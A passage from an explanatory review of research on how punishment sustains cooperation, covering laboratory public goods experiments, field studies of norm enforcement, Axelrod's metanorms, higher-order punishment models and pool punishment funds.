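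Alsobay and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, they spread 320 versions across the range of possibilities and ran most of them once. In the second, they ran 40 new versions several times each to check what they had learned. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards.

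On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second-wave drop could be due to chance. The effect on earnings varied widely between versions of the game. In one version from the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81, and in another it cut them from 0.72 to 0.40.

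Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict earnings in the second. The model explained about half the variation in earnings between versions. Neither the 53 academics nor the 500 members of the public who made the same predictions did much better, on average, than someone who predicted the same number every time. To see which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues scrambled them one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

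Communication mattered most by far. Scrambling the communication data increased prediction error by 60 percent, compared with 18 percent for the next most important feature, whether players started with their money in their own account or in the common pool. Punishment worked better when players could chat, and longer games made it more effective only when they could. This fits the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which punishers signal to one another before acting. People who can talk can also agree on what counts as a fair contribution and avoid all punishing the same person. The experiment did not test which of these explanations is right.

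Starting with the money in the common pool made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw all or none of it. Being able to reward others helped consistently. The size of the fine relative to the fee, which decides the outcome in many of the models, made almost no difference to the predictions. Alsobay and colleagues warn that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave, so these findings are weaker evidence than the result for communication.

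Longer games did less to improve punishment when players could see each other's earnings, even with chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people may lose the will to punish when they see that defectors and non-punishers earn more, or that they may fear retaliation. The first explanation is close to what the imitation models predict, since players can copy higher earners only if they can see who earns more.

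Lower earnings don't necessarily mean that people punished too much. A few scattered fines that fail to change anyone's behavior are also a waste.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

In the laboratory, punishing takes a few clicks and the target usually can't tell who did it. In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala (2012) argues that researchers have drawn too much from such experiments. He accepts what he calls the narrow reading, that the experiments measure psychological tendencies such as a willingness to pay to hurt a defector. He finds no good evidence for the wide reading, that they reproduce a mechanism that sustains cooperation in real life.

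Guala, drawing partly on anthropology, found no evidence for some researchers' claim that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Among the Tsimane, who farm in the Bolivian Amazon, people with few long-term interests in common tend to walk away from somebody who lets them down instead of punishing them. Walking away can protect the person who does it, so people are not as tempted to leave it to others. It works less well in a large group, where someone who stops cooperating also hurts the other cooperators.

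Guala also argues from history that communities with social dilemmas typically build institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome to carry out and give people reasons to keep cooperating over a longer period. The irrigation company that the Murray farmers own is an example.

Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that field evidence is not straightforward to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a role outside the laboratory too. One difficulty is that an anthropologist may see almost no punishment both where people cooperate because they expect others to punish them if they don't, and where they cooperate for other reasons. The rarity of punishment therefore does not settle the matter for either side.

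In *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), a response to the commentaries, Guala agreed that the motives are real and that the lack of evidence does not rule out costly punishment as a cause of cooperation, but still claimed that nobody had shown that uncoordinated costly punishment sustains cooperation in the field.

Several researchers have since staged offences in public to see whether bystanders would react. In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) broke two norms, including one against littering, in the main subway station in Athens. So many people pass through the station that a passenger has little to gain personally from correcting a stranger. Some passengers still punished the offenders, and men were more likely to do so than women.

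The sociologists Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone repeated the littering test at crowded transit stops in Bern, Zurich and New York (Fradera, 2016). Bystanders enforced the norm in all three cities, more often in Switzerland than in New York, but much less often than people punish in the standard laboratory experiment.

In the Zurich experiment, the less somebody contributed, the more the others punished them. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether larger offences also draw more punishment at German train stations, according to the science news service idw. Their actors dropped either a coffee cup or a coffee cup and a bag of trash, and travelers did not punish the larger offence more. One possible reason is that a person who drops a bag of trash seems more likely to react badly, so travelers have more reason to speak up but doing so is also riskier.

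These studies show that some strangers will confront an offender for no personal gain, but not that their doing so keeps stations clean, which is the claim Guala disputes. They also can't easily distinguish a bystander who is waiting for somebody else to act from one who doesn't care. Przepiorka and Berger (2016), in *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, came closer to this by having an accomplice play music on a phone in an open-plan train car and timing how long it took before anyone objected. Annoyed passengers who hoped somebody else would speak first would delay the first objection.

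### Where too few people punish

Players in small laboratory groups gain little from second-order free riding. The average player in the groups of four in Hangzhou spent 0.8 tokens a round on punishing, so a player who left punishment to the others would have saved about that much. Contributing nothing saved 12 tokens a round before any fines. Under replicator dynamics, selection for not punishing was about a fourteenth as strong as selection for unpunished defection. Such a slow decline in punishment could easily go unnoticed in ten rounds.

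The problem is more serious when a large group shares a modest benefit. In the groups of 40 where each token contributed returned 0.04 tokens to every member, contributing nothing instead of all 20 tokens saved a person 19.2 tokens a round, while fines averaged at most 2.7 tokens per person. Even with punishment, people contributed about 6 of their 20 tokens. No single member had much reason to pay for punishment, because if it led a defector to contribute all 20 tokens, each of the others would earn only 0.8 tokens more.

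The problem is probably also serious where punishing means confronting somebody face to face. The conversation is awkward or possibly dangerous, and a person can avoid it by pretending not to have noticed. Nobody at a train station can tell which travelers saw the litter and chose to walk past, whereas a computer in the laboratory could record who had paid to punish.

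## Does punishing the non-punishers solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to fine second-order free riders too. Suppose that in the group of five, three contributors fine the defector and a fourth does not, saving the fee of 0.5. If the other three then fine the fourth player 1 each, that player loses 3 to save 0.5. But each of the three pays a second fee to do this, so a player who fines defectors but not second-order free riders keeps 0.5 more than those who fine both. That player is a third-order free rider, which starts the regress that Elster described.

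Some theorists try to stop this regress by linking the kinds of punishment, so that a person who does one does them all. Others argue that higher-order punishment reduces the punisher's payoff so little that a weak force can sustain it.

### Axelrod's metanorms

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested second-order punishment in a computer simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He used the word metanorm for a norm that people must punish anyone who leaves a defection unpunished. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and found that its best-known result did not last.

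In the simulation, 20 players each get one chance to defect per round. Defecting earns a player 3 and costs each of the others 1. For each chance, the probability that any given player will see the defection is set at random. Players defect only when this probability is below their boldness, which varies from player to player. They also differ in vengefulness, the probability that they punish a defection they see. Each punishment takes 2 from the punisher and 9 from the defector. After every four rounds, players who earned far more than average leave two copies of themselves, players who earned far less leave none, and the rest leave one. Traits occasionally change at random.

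With only these rules, vengeful players pay fees that others avoid, so vengefulness falls, boldness rises and nearly everyone ends up defecting. Axelrod then added the metanorm. If a player sees a defection and ignores it, each of the 18 remaining players may notice and can fine that player 9 for a fee of 2. In all five runs of 100 generations, the norm against defecting took hold.

Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's metanorms model, in which agents can also punish non-punishers, 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

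The reason is that the metanorm at first deters all but the least visible defections. When everyone is fully vengeful, defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of being seen is below about 2.4 percent. Anyone who notices one of the few remaining defections can ignore it with little risk. If each of the 18 other players has a 1 percent chance of seeing the defection, ignoring it brings expected fines of 18 × 0.01 × 9, or about 1.6, while punishing it costs 2. Vengefulness therefore declines, which makes ignoring defections safer still, and eventually boldness returns. Vengefulness can also decline by neutral drift when no defections occur.

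The outcome also depends on how harsh the second-order fines are. In Axelrod's version, a player who ignored defections could be fined up to 342 times in a round and lose 3,078 in total, while defecting earned only 3. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the second-order fee and fine to a tenth of Axelrod's values, the norm quickly collapsed. They considered the milder values more realistic, citing Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at a latecomer to a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

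Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. Players then defected at somewhat higher risk of being seen, so others could also see who had let them go unpunished. A metanorm may therefore protect a norm better when people break it fairly often. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) also studied how norms collapse in long runs of Axelrod's model.

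### Linking cooperation and punishment

In Axelrod's model, a player's vengefulness governs both punishing defectors and punishing non-punishers, so no player can do the first without the second. This assumption rules out third-order free riding. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without this assumption, because players who followed the norm but did not enforce it would do better than the enforcers.

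*Evolution of Norms without Metanorms* (Yamagishi and Takahashi, 1994) applies the same idea one step earlier by assuming that a single trait determines both whether people cooperate and whether they punish defectors. Nobody can then contribute and leave the punishing to others, so cooperation does not need a metanorm. The earlier example of punishers and defectors, in which punishers take over once they exceed half the population, works the same way because it has no second-order free riders.

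The argument depends on why contributing and punishing go together. In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment, high contributors did most of the punishing, which fits a link between the two. But a correlation isn't enough, because others would copy any contributors who stopped punishing. The link would have to be something people can't easily undo, such as a sense of fairness that makes them both willing to contribute and angry at those who don't. Even then, angry people can keep quiet, as the Murray farmers did.

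### One rule for every order

Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper dealt with the regress through a single rule. People who follow their "moralistic" strategy contribute, punish defectors and punish anyone who fails to punish when they should. That includes people who fail to punish a non-punisher, so the rule covers every order of free riding.

In the group of five, suppose that one player defects by mistake, one contributor does not punish the defector, and the other three are moralists. The moralists fine the defector and then the non-punisher. A moralist who skips the second fine saves 0.5 but can expect a fine of 1 from each of the other two. Punishing is the better choice at every order, provided that the fines are large enough and moralists are common. Occasional mistakes help because nobody can see who does not punish while everyone contributes. But moralists, like other punishers, have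 trouble spreading when they are rare.

These calculations don't depend on what the contribution achieves. Suppose the rule required everyone to wear a hat that cost 1 and benefited nobody. A player who didn't wear it would save 1 but pay fines of 4, so everyone would wear the hat and be 1 poorer. This is why the paper's title refers to the evolution of cooperation "or anything else". Competition between groups, discussed earlier, could explain why groups end up with useful rules.

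### When copying the majority is enough

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) found the idea of an endless chain of people punishing non-punishers cogent but unrealistic, writing that it "seems like a mathematical trick". They proposed a chain that ends after a limited number of orders. Nobody punishes those who fail to punish at the last order, so something else has to keep people punishing there. They suggested conformity, which works alongside the usual tendency to copy those who earn more.

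For each order, let *p* be the share of people who punish at that order. Its rate of change is

*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *α*)*d* + *α*(2*p* − 1)],

where *α* is the weight people give to copying the majority and *d* is the difference in earnings between those who punish and those who don't, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last term is positive when more than half the population punishes. It also works against neutral drift, because it pulls people back towards the majority.

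The same equation applies to contributing. If nobody punishes, *d* is −1, and conformity can sustain contributions only if *α* is above one half. Henrich and Boyd thought so high a value very unlikely, because people who gave that much weight to the majority would never take up a useful new practice.

Punishing is much easier to sustain because it costs money only when somebody has done something wrong. Suppose that everyone intends to contribute and punish, but each person fails by mistake with a small probability *e*. In a group of *N* people, about *Ne* defect by mistake in a round, and each punisher pays the fee *φ* for each of them. This costs about *Neφ*. To put that on the scale from −1 to 1, Henrich and Boyd divide it by the largest possible difference in earnings, which is roughly the loss from being fined *ρ* by everyone in the group, or *Nρ*. Conformity therefore sustains first-order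 punishment when *α* exceeds approximately

*eφ*/*ρ*,

the error rate times the fee divided by the fine.

With an error rate of 1 percent, a fee of 0.5 and a fine of 1, the threshold is 0.005, so people need to give the majority only half a percent of the weight when deciding whom to copy.

Second-order punishment costs less than first-order punishment, because it is needed only if somebody defects by mistake and somebody else then fails to punish the defection. Each further order requires one more mistake, which multiplies the cost by about *Ne*, or 0.2 in a group of 20 with the same values.

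| Last order of punishment | Who is punished at that order | Average fees per round | Weight on the majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Defectors | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Second | People who did not punish defectors | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Third | People who did not punish those non-punishers | 0.004 | 0.02% |

However weak conformity is, it is strong enough to sustain punishment at some order. Once nearly everyone punishes at that order, people who fail to punish at the order below lose earnings. Even people who care only about earnings will then punish at the lower order, and the same process repeats at each order down to the original decision to contribute. For people to contribute, the group's combined fines usually have to exceed the cost of contributing, though conformity can make up some of the difference.

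In this example, a conformity weight of half a percent is enough to sustain first-order punishment, so the group would need no second-order punishment. Higher-order punishment matters only if conformity is weaker than that.

The costs shrink quickly only if mistakes are rare relative to the size of the group. In a group of 200 with an error rate of 1 percent, somebody defects by mistake in 87 percent of rounds. Second-order punishment then costs nearly as much as first-order punishment, and adding further orders of punishment helps much less.

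Because conformity works against punishers when they are rare, Henrich and Boyd relied on competition between groups to explain how cooperation spreads.

### Do such long chains exist?

Nobody has documented people routinely punishing those who failed to punish a non-punisher, let alone going several steps further. Henrich and Boyd raise this objection to an endless chain of punishment, and it also applies to longer versions of their own chain.

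The lack of observed higher-order punishment is weaker evidence than it seems, because such punishment would be rare even if the model were correct. In the group of 20, an occasion for second-order punishment arises in about one round in 30, and for third-order punishment in about one round in 165.

But the same rarity makes conformity harder, because people can copy the majority only if they know what it does. If third-order punishment almost never happens, they can't easily learn whether most people would carry it out. They would have to infer this from what others say or how they react to more common offences. The model instead treats the willingness to punish at each order as a trait that people can always observe and copy.

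Experiments can get around the rarity by creating the occasions and asking what people do.

### Experiments with players who could punish one another

*Cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kiyonari and Barclay, 2008) reports three experiments in which people played a cooperative game and could then reward or punish others for how they had treated cooperators and defectors. People supported those who had rewarded cooperators, both by rewarding them and by punishing those who had not rewarded anyone. But they did not reward those who had punished defectors or think better of them, and they did not punish non-punishers. Kiyonari's conference summary, *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, describes voluntary second-order punishment as "very rare" and second-order rewarding as common.

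This suggests that rewards may be better protected against second-order free riding than punishment is. It doesn't solve the problem for punishment, because the second-order rewards went to people who had rewarded others. Rewards also cost more as more people cooperate, which is the problem Oliver identified.

In other experiments, players were willing to pay for second-order punishment but used it differently. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004), players could punish others for their earlier punishing. According to Kamei and Putterman's later summary in *In Broad Daylight*, people who had punished above-average contributors received about three times as much second-order punishment as those who had punished below-average contributors. People who had punished no one received the least.

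Kamei and Putterman ran an experiment in which groups of four played 15 rounds, and players could pay 1 to fine another player 3. In the most successful version, players could see who had fined whom in the current and earlier rounds, and each round had a separate stage for responding to those fines. Contributions and earnings were clearly higher than with ordinary peer punishment, but Kamei and Putterman found little evidence that players achieved this by punishing non-punishers. The main difference was that players were less likely to retaliate against someone who had fined a low contributor than against someone who had fined a high one.

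### Third parties in India and the UK

Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, obtained a different result with third parties, who did not play the original game. The participants were 254 people at Newcastle University in England and 262 at Ashoka University in Sonipat, India. In a two-player mutual aid game, each player received 40 points and chose whether to send 16 to the other, which the experimenters tripled. The third parties, who gained nothing from cooperation, could then pay 1 point to reduce a player's earnings by 3.

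Some pairs had one third party and others had three. In another version with three, the third parties could also fine one another after seeing how the others had punished. Everyone played only once, so nobody could profit by changing someone else's future behaviour.

Kamei and colleagues found that third parties fined others for punishing defectors too little or not at all. They looked at cases in which a defector had taken advantage of a cooperator and one third party had punished the defector less than another had. The harsher third party fined the more lenient one in 55 percent of these cases in the UK and 61 percent in India.

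The effect of group size differed between the countries. In the UK, 83 percent of lone third parties punished such a defector. Third parties in groups of three punished significantly less often and less severely, as the theory of second-order free riding predicts. When the three could also fine one another, 74 percent punished, which was not clearly different from the 83 percent who punished alone. In India, only 37 percent of lone third parties punished, which left less room for a decline, and having others present did not reduce punishment.

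The table shows the average points a player kept after fines when the other player cooperated.

| Third parties | UK: cooperate | UK: defect | India: cooperate | India: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three who could fine one another | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

Without any fines, cooperating would have earned 72 and defecting 88. Second-order punishment made cooperation the better reply to a cooperator in the UK, but defecting still earned more in India. One reason is that third parties in India often fined cooperators too and were less likely to be fined for it.

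The change in incentives did not lead to more cooperation. In the UK, 67 percent of players cooperated when there was one third party, 81 percent when there were three, and 63 percent when the three could fine one another, but the differences were not statistically significant. Players chose before any punishment took place and had no chance to learn from experience, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation would have risen over time.

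Kamei and colleagues chose the two countries because family ties have historically been looser in the UK than in India, and earlier research had linked looser ties to greater willingness to punish on behalf of strangers. Family ties may be the explanation, but a study of one university in each country can't establish that.

### The Turkana

The Turkana, a herding people of about a million in northern Kenya, have no central authority to organise their wars. Warriors gather in groups of a few hundred to raid the cattle of neighbouring peoples, and each faces about a 1 percent chance of dying. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that the Turkana sustain participation by punishing cowards and deserters. A coward's age-mates, men born within a few years of one another who herd and raid together, may beat or fine him.

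Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, asked whether people also disapprove of a man who does not punish a coward. She told Turkana adults about a fictitious warrior who sees cowardice on a raid and either punishes the coward or doesn't, then asked whether he had done wrong and whether they would, for example, criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him. They disapproved far more of the warrior who did not punish than of the one who did. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also disapproved if he punished without consulting others, or punished an offender who was another group's responsibility.

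These norms would give a Turkana warrior a reason to do his share of punishing. But Mathew found no reports of anyone punishing a second-order free rider. She suggests that clear cases may be rare or hard to detect. Joining in a punishment is also less of a burden than going on a raid, so milder consequences, such as a loss of goodwill, may be enough to ensure it. Both explanations are plausible, but her evidence is what people said they would think and do.

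### Why the findings conflict

Some of the difference comes from how much people had to pay to object. Answering a question about a fictitious warrior costs nothing. In the third-party experiment, people made decisions about 30 possible situations, of which at most two counted, so spending 10 points on a fine in one of them cost less than 1 point on average. People may be more willing to punish non-punishers when it costs so little, which would fit Henrich and Boyd's argument that higher-order punishment needs little support because it is cheap. Cost can't explain everything, though, because players in the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues paid for second-order punishment and still spent the least on punishing non-punishers.

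Mathew offers another explanation. Most laboratory participants live in countries where police and courts punish wrongdoers and discourage private individuals from doing so, and informal norms about who should punish may have weakened there. Participants in Newcastle live under such institutions and still fined lenient third parties more than half the time, which counts against this as a general explanation.

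People's expectations of a non-punisher probably matter more. A player in a public goods game who contributes but does not punish has already done something for the group, so others may see no reason to object. They may even prefer that player, since other research that Mathew cites found that people like punishers less than second-order free riders and regard them as aggressive. A third party in Newcastle or Sonipat could only decide whether to punish, so the others had only that decision to judge. Among the Turkana, a coward's age-mates decide together whether he deserves punishment and are responsible for carrying it out, so anyone who then holds back has failed to do a job the group gave him.

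## How does pool punishment catch those who do not pay for it?

Under peer punishment, a second-order free rider goes unnoticed until somebody defects and the others have to decide whether to punish. Under pool punishment, players pay into a punishment fund before the game, so everyone can see who has not paid, even if all the players then contribute to the common good. The fund can fine the non-payers along with any defectors.

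*Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010) compares a punishment fund to settlers paying a sheriff, and to the Vienna underground. Anyone can board a train there without a ticket, but inspectors fine those they catch, and the inspectors must be paid even if every passenger has a ticket. Under peer punishment, passengers would attack fare dodgers themselves.

### The group of five with a fund

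In Zhang and colleagues' version of the five-player game, each player can pay 0.5 into a fund, and the fund takes 1 from each offender for every player who paid. If all five contribute and pay, each earns 1.5, the 2 from mutual aid minus the 0.5 payment. The table shows what the fifth player earns when the other four contribute and pay.

| Fifth player | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
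|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Contributes but does not pay | 2 | −2 |
| Defects | −1 | −1 |

If the fund fines only defectors, the fifth player saves 0.5 by not paying and loses nothing. Each of the other four can reason the same way, so nobody pays, the fund has no money and defection becomes the best choice. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

If the fund also fines non-payers, a player who withholds the 0.5 payment is fined 4. Contributing without paying is then worse than defecting, because the fine is the same and the contributor has also spent 1 on the common good. A cheater does best to withhold both payments, which saves 1.5, but this stops being worthwhile when two other players pay, because their payments lead to a fine of 2. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and it can survive some players dropping out as long as three still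 pay. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the fund still needs a way to get started.

### The model of Sigmund and colleagues

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* examines whether people who merely copy higher earners would end up with such a fund. Groups of *N* people form at random from a population of *M* and play the mutual aid game. Three of the five strategies come from the model by Hauert and colleagues. Non-punishing contributors give *c*, defectors give nothing, and non-participants receive a safe payoff *σ*. Pool punishers contribute *c* and pay *G* into the fund. Peer punishers contribute *c* and then pay a fee *γ* to impose a fine *β* on each defector.

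Suppose *m* people in a group take part. As before, a player receives *A* = *rck*/(*m* − 1) from the *k* other players who contribute. If the group contains *v* pool punishers, *w* peer punishers and *d* defectors, the payoffs are as follows.

| Strategy | Payoff if the fund fines only defectors | Payoff if the fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | *A* − *c* | *A* − *c* − *Bv* |
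| Defector | *A* − *Bv* − *βw* | *A* − *Bv* − *βw* |
| Non-participant | *σ* | *σ* |
| Pool punisher | *A* − *c* − *G* | *A* − *c* − *G* |
| Peer punisher | *A* − *c* − *γd* | *A* − *c* − *γd* − *Bv* |

The fund's fine, *Bv*, rises with the number of payers. Sigmund and colleagues suggest treating the fine as an average, because twice as many inspectors are twice as likely to catch an offender. If only one person in a group wants to take part, the game does not take place and that person also receives *σ*.

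Staying out has to pay more than a game in which everyone defects, and less than a game in which everyone contributes and pays into the fund:

0 < *σ* < (*r* − 1)*c* − *G*.

For peer punishment, the safe payoff must be below (*r* − 1)*c*, because peer punishers pay nothing when nobody defects. The simulations used a contribution of 1, a multiplier of 3 and a fund payment of 0.7, so the limit was 1.3 for pool punishment and 2 for peer punishment. The safe payoff was 1, which is below both limits.

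### Which strategy prevails

The long-run frequencies of the strategies have exact formulas if lower earners always copy higher earners and new strategies appear so rarely that the population moves from one uniform state to another.

Suppose first that peer punishment is unavailable and the fund fines only defectors. The population cycles from contributors to defectors to non-participants. A lone contributor or pool punisher among non-participants earns the same as they do, so that person is equally likely to give up or be copied. Two contributors or two pool punishers can play together and earn more than the non-participants, so their strategy spreads. But once everyone is a pool punisher, a contributor earns more by not paying into the fund, and the population returns to contributors and then to defectors.

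Movements into and out of each state balance when contributors, defectors and non-participants each have a long-run frequency of 2/7 and pool punishers have a frequency of 1/7. People therefore cooperate only three sevenths of the time, and pool punishers are the least common type.

If the fund also fines non-payers, contributors can no longer replace pool punishers, so the frequency of pool punishers becomes 1 and that of the other three strategies becomes 0. Each time the population reaches non-participation, contributors and pool punishers are equally likely to take over next. The cycle restarts if contributors take over and ends if pool punishers do, so the population reaches non-participation twice on average before pool punishers take over.

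| Punishment available | Contributors | Defectors | Non-participants | Pool punishers | Peer punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that fines only defectors | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | n/a |
| Fund that also fines non-payers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | n/a |
| Peer punishment | 2/(*M* + 8) | 2/(*M* + 8) | 2/(*M* + 8) | n/a | (*M* + 2)/(*M* + 8) |
| Peer punishment and a fund that fines only defectors | 6/(3*M* + 23) | 6/(3*M* + 23) | 4/(3*M* + 23) | 1/(3*M* + 23) | (3*M* + 6)/(3*M* + 23) |
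| Peer punishment and a fund that also fines non-payers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With peer punishment alone, a population of 100 consists of peer punishers 94 percent of the time, and only neutral drift can replace them. This does not change if they also fine contributors who do not punish, for much the same reason as in the model by Hauert and colleagues.

When both kinds of punishment are available, the outcome depends on whether the fund fines people who don't pay into it. If it doesn't, peer punishment prevails about 95 percent of the time, because a peer punisher among pool punishers saves the payment and has nobody to fine. If it does, peer punishers are fined too, and pool punishers win. This can take a long time if peer punishers get established first, because a lone pool punisher among them pays for a fund that nobody else supports. In a population of 100, about 400 new strategies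 appear, on average, before drift ends a period of peer punishment. When non-participants next take over the population, pool punishers have a one-in-three chance of being the ones to replace them.

If participation is compulsory, defectors take over in every version. With Zhang and colleagues' payoffs, a lone pool punisher among four defectors loses 1.5, which is half of what a lone peer punisher loses but still more than the defectors lose.

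### What stability costs

Pool punishers pay for punishment even when nobody breaks the rules. With the simulation's values, each member of a population of pool punishers earns 1.3, compared with 2 for peer punishers who have no defectors to fine. Peer punishment still earns more when its breakdowns are included, with a long-run average of about 1.9 for 100 people, calculated from the exact frequencies. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* sums this up as "Efficiency is traded for stability".

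People in the model copy whoever earns more at the moment, rather than choosing this trade. In a population of pool punishers, anyone who stops paying earns less than those who keep paying. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) describes its laboratory participants as "stably trapping each other" in this way.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* also reports simulations that varied how often people change strategy at random. When the fund fined only defectors, random changes in about 1 percent of updates were enough to destroy the cooperation that peer punishers had maintained, and most people then stayed out and earned 1. When the fund also fined non-payers, cooperation survived much higher rates of random change. Stability is therefore worth more when such changes are common, and a reliable 1.3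 is then better than what peer punishment delivers.

### Why one payment stops the regress

Under peer punishment, a player can pay to fine defectors and skip the separate fee for fining non-punishers. Under pool punishment, a single payment to the fund finances both kinds of fine. A player who doesn't want to pay for fining non-payers can only withhold the whole payment, which makes that player a non-payer, so there is no separate third-order offence.

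Boyd and Richerson's moralists also follow a single rule, but a moralist could ignore it unnoticed at the higher orders of punishment, where it seldom applies. Sigmund and colleagues argue that higher-order peer punishment breaks down for this reason. The fund payment, by contrast, is due in every game, and they describe it as a costly signal that is hard to fake.

The argument assumes that the fund fines the people it should. This happens automatically in the model, but in reality somebody has to collect the money and impose the fines, and that person may take bribes or neglect the work. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, point out that models of pool punishment assume a central authority with exclusive control over the fines, which rules out free riding beyond the second order. They also ask how people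 came to regard non-payers as offenders when nobody had yet heard of a punishment fund, since the model starts with that rule in place.

### Getting started without the freedom to stay out

Optional participation is as restrictive an assumption for punishment funds as for peer punishment, and Boyd and Mathew's objections apply to both. In the peer punishment model by Song and colleagues, with a safe payoff of 1, harm from non-participants raised the multiplier that punishers needed from about 2 to about 3. A fund that also relies on optional participation to escape defection would probably face a similar problem.

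Population size also affects how well pool punishment works. In a very large population, the outcome under a fund that fines non-payers depends on how common each strategy is at the start. With compulsory participation and the payoffs that Zhang and colleagues used, pool punishers earn more than defectors only if they make up more than 37.5 percent of the population. That threshold is lower than the 50 percent that peer punishers needed, but a small group of pool punishers still can't spread.

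Sasaki and colleagues found that, in a public goods game with a multiplier above 2, the option to stay out did not allow a few pool punishers to take over the population. Contributors, defectors and non-participants cycled without any of them disappearing. Rare pool punishers earned less than the others on average over a cycle and died out. A population of only pool punishers would have been stable once established.

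Sasaki and colleagues propose using a reward fund to help establish pool punishment. Some contributors, called rewarders, pay into a fund that multiplies their payments and shares the result only among those who contribute to the public good. Pool punishers receive an extra share. Even when participation is compulsory, contributors, defectors and rewarders replace one another in a cycle, and the extra reward lets a few pool punishers spread within it. As pool punishers become common, their fines drive out the contributors who pay for neither fund. They then displace the rewarders, who earn less, and the reward fund disappears. Sasaki and colleagues compare this to subsidies for green cars that expire once they have served their purpose.

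Sasaki and colleagues' reward fund depends on outside money, though, because they model it on matching funds for charity, in which an outside source adds to what donors give. They also build in the extra share for pool punishers. The model therefore better explains how a government or foundation could help a group set up a punishment fund than how a group would do so without outside help.

### A fund that people can see

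In the 2010 model, defectors defect even in a group full of pool punishers, because they do not know who else is in the group. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, let players find out whether a fund exists before they decide whether to contribute. This makes a new strategy possible, in which opportunists never pay into the fund but contribute to the common good if a fund exists and defect if it doesn't.

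In their main version, one payer is enough to set up a fund, and it fines each defector 1.5. With a contribution of 1, a multiplier of 3 and a fund payment of 0.7, a pool punisher among opportunists always earns 1.3, because everyone in the group then contributes. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the four others pays and nothing if none does. The two strategies do equally well when the chance that nobody else pays is 0.7/2, or 35 percent. In general, the share of opportunists settles at

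(*G* / ((*r* − 1)*c*))^(1/(*N* − 1)),

which is 77 percent here. The remaining 23 percent pay, and since 73 percent of groups contain at least one of them, people cooperate in 73 percent of groups.

This mixture needs neither the option to stay out nor fines for non-payers. Opportunists behave exactly like defectors when there is no fund, so drift can make them common in a population of defectors. Once they are common, a single payer gets a whole group to contribute and earns more than people in groups without a fund. The fund is an honest signal because the money is already in it, whereas a peer punisher's threat may be a bluff.

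Some second-order free riding remains in this mixture, but it is limited because a player who leaves the payment to others risks ending up in a group without a fund. Adding fines for non-payers makes everybody pay and cooperate, yet average earnings stay at 1.3. Groups that used to have no fund earn more, but the others now make five payments when one would have been enough.

Much of the cost of stability comes from assuming that every payer pays the full amount. Schoenmakers and colleagues also considered a fund with a fixed total cost of 0.7, split among the payers. The share of opportunists fell to about 65 percent and average earnings rose to 1.65. When non-payers were also fined, everyone paid 0.14 and earned 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. Splitting a fixed cost works if a fund of that size can deter a whole group, as a police station might, but not if each additional person requires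 more policing.

The result also depends on people knowing about the fund, since the mixture was stable only if at least roughly three quarters of players knew it existed. A fund that needs several payers is also harder to start. When each payer added only 0.6 to the fine, it took two payers to make contributing worthwhile, so a lone payer among opportunists spent money without changing anyone's behavior. A mixture with many payers could still be stable, but unless people could stay out, whether the population reached it depended on its starting mix.

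### Letting every strategy compete

Schoenmakers and colleagues considered five strategies, and a sixth might have changed their result. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) therefore included every strategy their game allowed. A player could support a fund that fined defectors, a fund that fined contributors, both or neither, and could contribute or defect in response to each of the four possible combinations of funds. These choices give 64 strategies, and staying out of the game is the 65th.

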